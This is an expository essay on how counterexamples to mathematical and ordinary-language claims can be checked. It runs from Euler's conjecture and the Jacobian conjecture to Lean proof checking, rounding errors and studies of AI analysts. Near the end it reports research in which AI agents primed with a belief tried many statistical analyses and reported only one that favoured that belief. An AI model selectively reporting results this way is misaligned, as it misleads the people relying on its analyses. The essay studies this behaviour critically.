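In 1778, Leonhard Euler conjectured that a fifth power is never the sum of fewer than five smaller fifth powers, a fourth power never the sum of fewer than four smaller fourth powers, and so on. All the numbers have to be positive and whole. L. J. Lander and T. R. Parkin refuted this in 1966 with a computer search that found

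27^5 + 84^5 + 110^5 + 133^5 = 144^5.

For the part of Euler's sum of powers conjecture about sums of four fifth powers, x is a list of five positive whole numbers, and P(x) is the statement that the fifth powers of the first four don't add up to the fifth power of the last. The list (27, 84, 110, 133, 144) is a counterexample because 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ and 144⁵ both equal 61,917,364,224. The check needs no reference solution because a program can calculate P(x) directly.

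How somebody found the numbers doesn't affect the check either. Noam Elkies refuted Euler's sum of powers conjecture for fourth powers in 1988 using advanced theory instead of a plain search, but anyone can check his example in the same way. Euler knew that 59^4 + 158^4 = 133^4 + 134^4. That equation is correct, but it doesn't refute the conjecture, which is about sums that equal a single power.

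The program must also be able to store the numbers exactly. If it uses unsigned 32-bit integers, it keeps only the remainder after division by 2^32. Since 256^4 is exactly 2^32, the program would store it as 0 and conclude that 256^4 + 1^4 = 1^4. This would seem to refute Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that a^n + b^n = c^n has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is above 2. Python's integers don't have this limit.

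### When the claim says that something exists

Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as 28 is the sum of 5 and 23. It has the form "for every x there is some y", so to confirm a counterexample x, a program would have to show that no suitable y exists. It can do this by trying all the primes below x, which might take a long time for a huge x but would eventually finish.

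A program cannot confirm a counterexample to the twin prime conjecture by searching. The conjecture says that above every number x there is a pair of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A counterexample would be an x with no such pair above it. Confirming one would require a proof, because a program would never finish searching all the larger numbers.

| Form of the claim | Example | What confirms a proposed x |
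|---|---|---|
| Every x has a property that a program can calculate | Euler's conjecture | One calculation |
| For every x there is some y within a known limit | Goldbach's conjecture | A run that tries every y |
| For every x there is some y, with no limit | The twin prime conjecture | A proof that no y exists |
| Every infinite object of some kind has a property | The invariant subspace problem, below | A proof about the object |

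The Collatz conjecture belongs in the third row, but running a program could confirm some of its possible counterexamples. It concerns the sequence from van der Meulen's study, which halves an even number and replaces an odd number n with 3n + 1. The conjecture says that every positive starting number eventually reaches 1, so y is the number of steps to reach 1.

A starting number could fail in two ways. Its sequence might enter a cycle that doesn't include 1, or it might never repeat a number and so grow without limit. A program can confirm a cycle by following the sequence until a number repeats, just as a tool can detect an endless loop from a repeated state.

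Nobody has found such a cycle, but they do occur if the rule multiplies odd numbers by 5 instead of 3. Starting from 13, this rule gives

13, 66, 33, 166, 83, 416, 208, 104, 52, 26, 13.

Ten steps are enough to refute the claim that every starting number reaches 1 under the new rule. The number 7 probably refutes it too, because its sequence seems to grow for ever, but nobody has proved that. Computing more of the sequence could not confirm that it grows for ever, just as running a program cannot confirm that it never halts.

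For the original rule, mathematicians have shown that any new cycle would have more than 100 billion steps. A computer could follow a cycle of roughly that length in minutes or hours if someone supplied a number in it. A sequence that grows without limit would also be a counterexample, but the person who proposed it would have to supply a proof along with the starting number.

### The Jacobian conjecture

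Sometimes a short calculation can prove that no y exists. In July 2026, such a calculation settled a question that Ott-Heinrich Keller raised in 1939. Stephen Smale included the question in his 1998 list of challenges for the next century, according to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*.

Keller's conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A map on three numbers has nine partial derivatives, the rates at which each output changes with each input. The determinant of the 3×3 matrix of these derivatives, called the Jacobian determinant, describes how the map scales volume near a point. The conjecture is that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the first one.

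The claim is that every map that meets the condition has a polynomial inverse. A counterexample can be checked without trying the infinitely many polynomial maps that might be the inverse. If a map that meets the condition sends two different points to the same place, it has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send that one point back to both.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, found a map that does this. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, he used Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's language models. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, writes out the map in full:

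```
f1 = (1 + xy)^3 z + y^2 (1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
f2 = y + 3x (1 + xy)^2 z + 3x y^2 (4 + 3xy)
f3 = 2x - 3x^2 y - x^3 z
```

The map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). The first is easy to check, since almost every term is zero. For the second, xy is −3/2, which gives

- f1 = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- f2 = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- f3 = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

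The third point works out the same way with a few signs reversed.

This shows that the map lacks the property. To meet the condition, its determinant must also be constant, which means it must have the same value at each of infinitely many points. Anyone who knows a little calculus can confirm by hand that the determinant is −2 at (0, 0, 0), but checking one point doesn't prove that it is constant.

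A computer algebra program can multiply out the determinant and check that every term except −2 cancels. Testing a finite number of points would also work. The highest powers in the three formulas limit the determinant to degree 14, and a polynomial in one variable with degree at most 14 can't take the same value at 15 different points unless it is constant. Applying this to one variable at a time shows that if the determinant is −2 at all 3,375 combinations of 15 values of x, 15 of y and 15 of z, it is −2 everywhere.

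Gao checked the identities with exact fractions, and *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) also gets −2 by direct computation. Neither check requires trusting Alpöge or the model, or knowing why the map works. Four days later, the mathematician David Speyer explained the map by relating it to the tangent lines of a curve. The map uses the fact that several tangents can pass through one point, as two tangents of a parabola do at any point outside it.

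The conjecture has many counterexamples, as the greedy coin program does. Anyone can extend the map to four or more dimensions by adding coordinates that it leaves unchanged. The day after Alpöge's announcement, a mathematician named Gallagher published an infinite family of counterexamples in three dimensions. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

### Refuted, but by which number?

Mathematicians can also prove that a claim has a counterexample without finding one. In 1919, George Pólya conjectured that for every n above 1, at least half of the numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors. Repeated factors count separately, so 8 = 2 × 2 × 2 has three. Up to 10, the numbers 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 have an odd number of factors and the other five have an even number, so the claim just holds.

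Pólya's conjecture says that for every n of 2 or more, at least half of the numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. A program can check this for any given n by factorising and counting. C. Brian Haselgrove disproved the conjecture in 1958 by proving that a counterexample exists, without finding one. He estimated its size at about 10^361, which is far too large to check by counting. Two years later, R. Sherman Lehman found that the conjecture fails at 906,180,359. Minoru Tanaka showed in 1980 that the smallest counterexample is 906,150,257, so testing every n up to 900 million would not have disproved the conjecture. A computer can now repeat the count in minutes.

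The Mertens conjecture hasn't reached that second stage. It concerns a sum, M(n), over the whole numbers from 1 to n that aren't divisible by a square above 1. Each number with an even number of prime factors adds 1, and each with an odd number subtracts 1. M(10) is −1, because 1, 6 and 10 each add 1 while 2, 3, 5 and 7 each subtract 1. In 1897, Franz Mertens conjectured that M(n) always lies between −√n and √n when n is above 1.

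Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved this in 1985. They used a theorem that connects M(n)/√n with a sum of waves whose frequencies come from the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which encodes how the primes are distributed. If a suitably weighted sum of the waves is above 1 at a single point, the theorem guarantees that M(n)/√n is above 1 for infinitely many n. They calculated 2,000 of the zeros to about 100 decimal places, looked for a point where the waves reinforce each other, and found one where the sum is about 1.06.

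Anyone can repeat that calculation, so execution is part of the evidence here too. But the calculation confirms only a fact about waves. The theorem then implies that a counterexample exists, without identifying a particular n. János Pintz proved in 1987 that there is one below e^(3.21 × 10^64). Others have since lowered this limit enormously, but it still has far too many digits to write out.

A program could check a counterexample to the Mertens conjecture if someone found a small enough n, since M(n) is a count. The difficulty is the size of n. A benchmark that accepted only explicit counterexamples would give Odlyzko and te Riele no credit, although they disproved the conjecture, because they did not produce a specific n.

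### When the counterexample is infinite

Other counterexamples are infinite objects that can't be given to a program as input. The invariant subspace problem is about operators on ℓ², the space of infinite lists of complex numbers whose squared absolute values have a finite sum. An operator turns each list into another. It must be linear, meaning that it preserves addition and multiplication by a number, and bounded, meaning that it never enlarges a list by more than some fixed factor.

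A subspace is a set of lists that contains all sums and multiples of its members. It is closed if it contains every limit that its members approach, and invariant if the operator never takes a list out of it. For example, one operator moves every entry one place to the right and puts a 0 at the front. The lists that begin with 0 form a closed invariant subspace for it, because the operator always produces a list that begins with 0.

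The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded linear operator on ℓ² has a closed invariant subspace other than {0} and the whole space. A counterexample is an operator that has only those two. To confirm one, a mathematician has to rule out infinitely many other subspaces, most of which are infinite-dimensional.

Experts have made mistakes on the invariant subspace problem. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced in 2013 that the answer was yes. Within days, others found a gap in the proof, and the two withdrew it. In 2023 Per Enflo, who had helped settle the question for a wider class of spaces, also posted a paper answering yes.

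On 2 December 2026, Anthropic published a counterexample in a five-page paper signed by its model Claude, so the answer is no. An internal research model had found the argument on 14 November, and Anthropic's researchers then read and confirmed it. The paper builds the operator as the limit of a sequence of simpler ones. Each of these is nilpotent on some finite-dimensional part of ℓ², meaning that applying it enough times turns every vector in that part into zero.

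Each of the simpler operators maps its finite-dimensional part into itself, so that part is an invariant subspace. If a program tested these operators, every one would support the false claim. Only the limit is a counterexample, and the paper proves this by assuming that the limit has a non-trivial closed invariant subspace and deriving a contradiction.

Claude had drawn on an October result by OpenAI about hyperinvariant subspaces. A hyperinvariant subspace of an operator is invariant under that operator and every operator that commutes with it, meaning the two give the same result in either order. An operator without a non-trivial hyperinvariant subspace may still have a non-trivial invariant one, so OpenAI's example refuted a stronger claim and left the original question open.

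### What a proof checker adds

Anthropic also published the proof in Lean, a proof assistant, which checks that each step follows from axioms, definitions and earlier steps. The operator is infinite, but the proof is a finite text, so a program can check all of it. Like the certificates for hard-to-check promises, the proof may be hard to find but is easy to check.

Running a program establishes its result on one input. A proof checker instead confirms an argument that covers every subspace at once, without running the operator or sampling subspaces. It could confirm in the same way that a Collatz sequence grows forever, if somebody found a proof.

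*Learning to Disprove* (2026) trains language models to combine the two steps. One model proposes a concrete counterexample, then a second writes a Lean proof that it works. One of the paper's examples takes a statement about a sequence and drops the condition that the thirteenth term isn't 420. The counterexample given for the resulting statement has 420 as its thirteenth term. If the original statement was true, every counterexample had to have this value, because any other would have refuted the original as well.

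A proof checker can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one that made Lean accept a tiny, bogus proof of the theorem. The bug affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers fixed it in the first test release of 4.34.0.

The invariant subspace proof uses Lean 4.34.1. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes rebuilding the proof and running it through three separate checkers, written in different programming languages, all of which accepted it. Using several checkers, like using several reference solutions, protects against a bug in one of them. The audit also confirmed that the proof has no unfinished steps and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. When the site withheld one of those axioms as a test, the checker correctly rejected the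 proof.

More checkers don't help if the formal statement is wrong, just as a proof about a reference solution doesn't help if its specification is wrong. Suppose the file omitted the requirement that the space be infinite-dimensional. A one-dimensional space has only the two trivial subspaces, so every operator on it would count as a counterexample, and Lean would correctly accept a proof of a few lines. Google DeepMind, which publishes formal statements of open problems, notes in its version of this problem that the dimension must be at least 2 for this reason.

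Leaving out the word "closed" would cause the opposite mistake, because every operator would then have a non-trivial invariant subspace and no counterexample could exist. For any operator T and any list v that isn't all zeros, the finite sums of multiples of v, Tv, T(Tv) and so on form a subspace that T keeps within itself. A standard theorem shows that this subspace is never the whole of ℓ². Go Check Yourself proves this in Lean. It also confirms that the proof of Anthropic's theorem no longer passes when the requirement that subspaces be closed is removed.

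Anthropic acknowledges in its files that no machine checks whether the Lean statement matches the paper's, and a separate document lists the differences. Matemáticas y sus fronteras mentions two: the Lean version uses a weaker kind of limit to build the operator, and one estimate has an extra factor of 2. These differences affect the proof, but an operator with no non-trivial closed invariant subspace is a counterexample however it is built. The auditors expanded each definition in the final Lean statement and found that the statement describes the original problem.

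A program can compare a proved theorem with the intended one when people have already agreed on a formal statement of it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes a Lean proof of that theorem by a team of AI agents. A tool compared the theorem the agents had proved with the version in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and found that the two matched. People then have only one short statement to read, which is much easier than reading the proof. A new claim may not have an agreed formal statement, in which case people have to write and check one themselves.

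### Rounding errors

All the calculations so far either used whole numbers or fractions, or came with a proof that controlled the errors. Many claims are about real numbers, which computers usually round to about 16 digits. Rounding can make a true claim seem to have a counterexample.

Rounding can make a program report a counterexample to a true claim. For example, the average of a list is never larger than its largest member, but a program that uses the usual floating-point arithmetic to add 0.1 three times and divide by 3 gets 0.10000000000000002, which is larger than 0.1. The program has no bug in the ordinary sense. It stores 0.1 as a nearby binary fraction, then rounds again after adding and dividing.

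Rounding can also hide a real counterexample. For example, √2 and √8 disprove the claim that the product of two irrational numbers is always irrational, because their product is 4. But the same kind of program computes the product as 4.000000000000001, so its check for a whole number may fail.

Exact fractions settle the first case. If the program stores 0.1 as 1/10, the sum is 3/10 and the average is 1/10. Fractions can't represent √2, but algebra settles the second case, since the square of √2 × √8 is 2 × 8 = 16.

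Interval arithmetic is useful for the many numbers that allow neither method. The program keeps a lower and an upper bound for each number instead of one rounded value. It rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up, so the true value must lie between them. To refute the claim that f(x) is never negative, the program must compute an upper bound below 0 for f(x). If 0 lies between the bounds, the result is inconclusive, and the program can try again with more digits.

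Take the claim that e^(π√n) is never a whole number when n is a positive whole number. To 25 digits, n = 163 gives

262,537,412,640,768,744.0000000,

which looks like a counterexample. With 40 digits, interval arithmetic shows that the value is slightly below this whole number, between ...743.9999999999992 and ...743.9999999999993. The claim survives, and in fact mathematicians have proved it.

Interval arithmetic works for inequalities, but it can't confirm that two numbers are exactly equal. If some e^(π√n) were a whole number, every interval the program computed for it would contain that whole number and others very close to it, no matter how many digits the program used, so a counterexample that depends on exact equality between such numbers needs a proof.

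### Claims about machine learning

Researchers in machine learning and optimisation often make claims about functions of real numbers. One plausible but false claim is that a function is convex if it is convex in each variable separately. A function is convex if its value halfway between any two points is never above the average of its values at those points. This definition is enough for the smooth functions used here.

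The function f(x, y) = xy refutes the claim that a function is convex whenever it is convex in each variable separately. If either variable is fixed, the graph is a straight line, which is convex. But f(1, −1) and f(−1, 1) are both −1, so a convex function could be at most −1 at the midpoint (0, 0), where f is 0. A program could find this counterexample by trying small integers, without any rounding error.

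*CRAFT*, published in 2026, uses searches of this kind to correct language models. A model labels a claim in ordinary mathematical English as true, false or uncertain, and gives a reason. A separate program, the verifier, then searches for a counterexample. If it finds one, the model receives it and can repair the claim, for instance by adding a condition. The verifier also tests the repaired claims. If a thorough search finds no counterexample, the model may re-evaluate a claim it labeled false.

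The benchmark has 50 claims from 25 areas of machine learning and optimisation. Feedback from the verifier did not lower the accuracy of any of the seven models tested, and it raised that of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, from 39 correct judgments (78%) to 47 (94%).

This is a large improvement for that model, but the benchmark is small and contains only claims that a program can try to falsify. The 25 standard repairs also passed when the verifier tested them again, which is encouraging but doesn't prove them, because the search can miss rare failures. *CRAFT* reports that the verifier is only as reliable as its search.

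Claims about what happens in the long run are harder to test this way. Gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks, looks for the minimum of a function by repeatedly stepping downhill. For f(x) = x² with step size s, each step replaces x with (1 − 2s)x. Someone might claim that it approaches the minimum at 0 from every starting point, whatever positive step size we choose. Starting from 1, three step sizes behave as follows:

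| Step size | First values of x | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −1, 1, −1 | Repeats for ever |
| 1.5 | 1, −2, 4, −8 | Moves further away for ever |
| 0.01 | 1, 0.98, 0.9604, 0.9412 | Approaches 0 slowly |

The first is a counterexample that a run can confirm, because x returns to an earlier value, as in a Collatz cycle. The second is also a counterexample, and unlike the Collatz case it can be proved in one line, because every step doubles the distance from 0. The third isn't a counterexample, but x is still about 0.13 after 100 steps, so a verifier that stopped there and required x to be below 0.1 would wrongly report that the method had failed.

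## Claims stated in ordinary language

The mathematical claims above had exact definitions, so people could agree on what a counterexample would be even when no program could check one. Most claims lack such definitions. For example, "coffee is good for you" doesn't specify which people or how much coffee, so there are no agreed conditions for testing it. "Good" might mean a longer life or a better mood, so there is no definite property for a program to compute. There is also no reference solution that gives the right answer for a particular coffee drinker.

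### Vague terms

A cashier might say that the greedy method is safe for small amounts. This claim is vague, but it has a clear counterexample. With coins of 1, 3 and 4, the method fails at 6, which anyone would call small. With coins of 1, 50 and 98, it first fails at 100, where it gives 98+1+1 instead of 50+50. A program can confirm that the method used three coins when two were enough, but it can't confirm that 100 is a small amount.

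Philosophers call 100 a borderline case of a small number if it is neither clearly small nor clearly not small. More information settles some borderline cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a mother who can't tell by looking whether her son is obese, and so calculates his body mass index. But no measurement will settle whether a man 1.8 metres tall is tall, because we already know his height.

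A tester who defines "small" as "below 50" changes the claim. The encyclopedia illustrates this with a riddle: if you cut one head off a two-headed man, have you decapitated him? Someone who defines "decapitate" as "remove a head" answers a different question. Contest judges can settle an unclear problem statement because they have the authority to say what it means, but nobody has that authority over the word "small".

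Vagueness can even make a counterexample impossible to identify when there seems to be one. An example is the claim that anyone who is a child today will still be a child tomorrow. A one-day-old is a child and a 100-year-old isn't, so in classical logic the claim must fail on some day in between. Nobody can say which day, and no calculation will find it the way one found the smallest counterexample to Pólya's conjecture. Some philosophers respond by using a non-classical logic.

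### Generalisations that allow exceptions

Penguins refute the claim that all birds fly, but most people who say "birds fly" know about penguins and don't withdraw the remark. Linguists call such sentences generics. Cohen (2022) notes in *Genericity* that every known human language seems to have them, although their meaning is far from clear.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* gives examples that show "birds fly" does not mean that most birds fly, so a program cannot check the claim just by counting the birds that fly.

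| Generic | Share with the property | Do people accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ticks carry Lyme disease | about 1% | yes |
| Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus | under 1% | yes |
| Books are paperbacks | over 80% | no |
| Humans are right-handed | over 90% | no |

No single cut-off fits this table. Cohen has proposed a more flexible rule, under which a generic can also be true if members of the group are more likely to have the property than members of comparable groups. The rule makes "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" true because mosquitoes are more likely to carry it than other insects are. But if fleas carried the virus more often and vastly outnumbered all other insects, the rule would make the sentence false, even though people could still catch the virus from mosquitoes.

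Scientists also use generic language. Lemeire's *Why Use Generic Language in Science?* quotes the sentence "Americans overestimate social class mobility". A single American who estimates mobility accurately doesn't refute that claim.

Language models can misread generics, such as "birds fly", as universal claims. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models on 20 patterns of reasoning. In the simplest, the model is told that birds fly and that Tweety is a bird, and should tentatively conclude that Tweety flies, unless it is also told that Tweety doesn't. Several of the best models did well, but most of the 28 either treated generics as universal or failed to separate tentative conclusions from certain ones. A model that reads "birds fly" as "all birds fly" will offer a penguin as a counterexample, even though the generic allows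 exceptions.

### Statistical claims

"Swans tend to be white" is a claim about how often swans are white. In an answer on AskPhilosophers, Maitzen (2016) contrasts it with "all swans are white", which a single black swan refutes.

A set of cases can refute a statistical claim even though one case can't. One such claim is that, with coins of 1, 3 and 4, the greedy method is optimal for at least 80% of the amounts from 1 to 100. The method's failure at 6 doesn't refute this, but the full list of 24 failures does, because it means the method is optimal for only 76% of the amounts.

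Nobody can list every swan, so a tester has to take a sample, and the result depends on where the sampled swans come from. Maitzen points out that the claim may be false in parts of Australia. An accurate count there could seem to refute a claim that is true of swans worldwide.

### Blaming another assumption

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that a failed prediction in science is weaker than a counterexample, because a hypothesis predicts nothing by itself. Scientists also need assumptions about their instruments and about everything else that might affect the result. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but Duhem wrote that the experiment "does not designate which one should be changed".

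The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates this with two planets. Newton's theory, together with the assumption that there were seven planets, gave the wrong orbit for Uranus. Astronomers kept the theory and rejected the assumption. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth planet would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also disagreed with the theory, astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, close to the sun. Vulcan did not exist, and Mercury's orbit had no satisfactory explanation until Einstein replaced Newton's theory.

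In the mid-twentieth century, the philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the argument to all knowledge. He held that we can keep any belief "come what may" if we are willing to change enough of the others, and that we can even decide we are hallucinating if necessary. Larry Laudan replied that this shows only that people could do so, not that it would be reasonable. Quine's defenders can answer that our standards of reasonableness are also beliefs we can revise.

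Laudan's reply seems good enough for most practical disputes, because people can often test the other assumptions separately. Astronomers had to find a planet to check the assumption about Uranus. Running a contest program relies on only a few assumptions, including that the validator and the reference solution are correct, and a judge can examine each one in an afternoon.

### The counterexample game

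Philosophers have long attacked definitions with counterexamples. In Plato's *Republic*, Cephalus suggests that justice is paying back what you owe. Socrates objects that a friend might lend you a weapon while sane and want it back after going mad. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models take part in this kind of exchange.

Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a simple definition for each of 20 concepts, such as "friend", "game" and "to lie". One copy of a model proposed a case that the definition would misclassify, another revised the definition, and the process repeated. In one version, Claude Opus 4.5 took every turn for 10 rounds. In another, three models from different companies took turns at random for 50 rounds.

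There was no program to run, so people had to decide whether the counterexamples were valid. Drucker, Mahowald and three philosophy graduate students judged 60 of Opus's counterexamples without knowing which round each came from. Opus judged the same 60, and then many more that no person rated.

On average, the five human raters accepted 32% of the 60 counterexamples, while Opus accepted 60%. Of the raters' 300 judgments, 108 differed from Opus's, and in 96 of those Opus had accepted a counterexample that the rater rejected. When Opus rejected a counterexample, a rater agreed 90% of the time, but when Opus accepted one, a rater agreed only 47% of the time. Opus may have accepted more partly because it was judging its own work.

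The human raters didn't agree closely with each other either. Drucker and Mahowald measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree.

| Who is compared | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two human raters | 57% to 78% | 0.10 to 0.38 |
| One human rater and Opus | 57% to 72% | 0.23 to 0.46 |
| The human majority and Opus | 68% | 0.42 |

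These figures are better than chance, so some counterexamples do seem better than others. All six judges accepted a stressed professional poker player as a counterexample to "a game is an activity done for fun". But they split over children's make-believe with no fixed rules. Opus and one person counted it as a game, and the other four people didn't. Vagueness also caused trouble. One definition of "neighbour" required close proximity, and the proposed counterexample was a rural family whose nearest neighbour lived two miles away. The judges rejected it because two miles can be close in the countryside.

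Over 50 rounds, the average length of the definitions rose from 11 words to 95, while Opus's rating of their accuracy improved slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed level. The share of counterexamples that Opus considered valid fell from 48% to 9%. The accuracy ratings suggest that this fall doesn't mean the definitions got much better, though the ratings come from the same unreliable judge. In a programming contest, a similar fall might mean that the program had improved.

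Drucker and Mahowald found that the models often repaired a definition by adding a list of exceptions, although they were instructed not to. Lakatos objected when mathematicians did the same. Newer models may propose better cases and repairs, but this wouldn't resolve the philosophers' disagreement about make-believe.

### Turning a claim into a program

Translating a claim into code and running it is appealing because programming languages are among the few languages without vagueness. One example is the claim "this sorting method is faster on nearly sorted data", made about insertion sort, which takes the items one at a time and moves each back past any larger ones.

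The claim doesn't say what the method is faster than. We can choose merge sort, which divides the list as evenly as possible, sorts each half in the same way and merges the results. One translation is then:

```
H(x): x lists the numbers 1 to 1,000 in some order, and
      removing at most 10 of them leaves the rest in order
P(x): insertion sort makes fewer comparisons on x than merge sort
```

The list 11, 12, ..., 1000, 1, 2, ..., 10 is a counterexample. Insertion sort has to move each of the last ten numbers past 990 larger ones, so it makes 10,898 comparisons in all. Merge sort makes at most 8,977 on a list of this length.

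Another programmer might define "nearly sorted" to mean that no number is more than one place from where it belongs. Our list no longer qualifies, because the 1 is 990 places away. Under this definition, the claim is true. A list that does qualify differs from the sorted one only by swaps of separate neighbouring pairs, so at most 500 pairs are in the wrong order. Insertion sort then makes at most 999 + 500 = 1,499 comparisons, while merge sort always makes at least 4,932.

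The size of the list also matters. The table shows the number of comparisons for a list with every neighbouring pair swapped, and for one with the smallest 1% of the numbers at the end.

| Items | Insertion sort, pairs swapped | Insertion sort, smallest 1% at end | Merge sort, any list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 148 | 197 | 316 to 573 |
| 1,000 | 1,498 | 10,898 | 4,932 to 8,977 |
| 10,000 | 14,998 | 999,998 | 64,608 to 123,617 |

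With the smallest 1% at the end, insertion sort makes fewer comparisons than merge sort at 100 items but more at 1,000. The result at 1,000 changes if we count how often each method moves a number. Insertion sort then makes 9,910 moves, and a merge sort that copies every number once per merge makes 9,976, so insertion sort is ahead by less than 1%. If "faster" means faster by at least 5%, insertion sort no longer qualifies. If we timed the programs instead, we would also have to choose a computer and a compiler.

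The translation also made the claim apply to every list. The person who made the claim may have meant only that the method is usually faster. In that case, one list on which it is slower doesn't refute the claim, and the tester has to decide which lists are typical.

Running a test can therefore refute the claim as translated into code, but it refutes the original claim only as far as the translation is faithful. Similarly, a Lean proof settles a conjecture only if the formal statement matches it. The tester can ask the person who made the claim to approve the translation before running it. Failing that, a good counterexample works under every reasonable translation. For example, if insertion sort were slower on a list with just one neighbouring pair out of order, it would be hard to argue that the list wasn't nearly sorted.

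### One question, many programs

Claims about people leave even more to decide. In one study, 29 teams of researchers used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found statistically significant evidence that they do, and nine didn't.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, repeated the experiment with language models in place of the teams, using these data and two other datasets. They fixed the hypothesis and the quantity to estimate, but let the models choose the rest of the analysis. A separate model rejected about a third of the 4,946 analyses as unsound. The remaining analyses still reached different conclusions. On a question about television news and political views, some found a positive effect and others found a negative one.

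An analyst who wants a particular answer can look for a translation of the claim that gives it. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) told AI agents to believe one side of a debate, such as whether coffee is healthy or whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent tried 100 statistical models and reported one. Agents with opposite beliefs tended to report opposite results, and on the immigration question they did so even after the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real connection.

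An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 reports, and most of the human experts who read a sample of 40 passed 31 of them. The reports that passed had turned the question into an analysis in a defensible way, but the reviewers couldn't see the 99 other analyses that each agent had left out.

Writing down more of the choices in advance helps make results more consistent. When Bertran and colleagues gave their models one human team's documented method for the red-card data, the estimates clustered around that team's result. This shows that the method was clear enough for others to follow, but not that it was the right way to test for bias.

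*Fisher-R1* (2026) grades an agent by comparing its statistical result and its decision about the hypothesis with a hidden answer key. If a question allows several defensible methods, a reasonable answer may differ from the key and be marked wrong.

### Code as a general medium

Sinha and colleagues hope that code can do much more than check contest programs. In an appendix, they call it "a general medium" for verification because models can use it to run simulations, analyse data and test hypotheses. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) similarly describes scientific hypotheses turning from "free-floating sentences" into programs with adjustable settings.

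*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025) describes a system that first checks whether a proposed experiment is relevant to the hypothesis. If it is, an agent writes and runs the analysis and reports a p-value, the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the effect didn't exist. The relevance check is needed because running the analysis can't show whether the experiment faithfully tests the hypothesis.

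The code must also carry out the experiment the researchers planned. *Beyond Execution* (2026) warns that agents sometimes write programs that run without errors but break the experiment's rules, which can lead researchers to dismiss a valid claim. Some questions also need evidence that no computer has. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) argues that software has strong tests, but claims in much of empirical science must be checked against nature, so researchers need new experiments and independent replications.

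Sinha and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that many scientific hypotheses are hard to formalise in a way that code can check. Code can still be a general medium for testing claims, as they hope, once someone has made those claims precise. For other claims, they suggest evaluating counterexamples stated only in natural language. This would need judges, and in the counterexample game even trained philosophers often disagreed about which counterexamples were valid.
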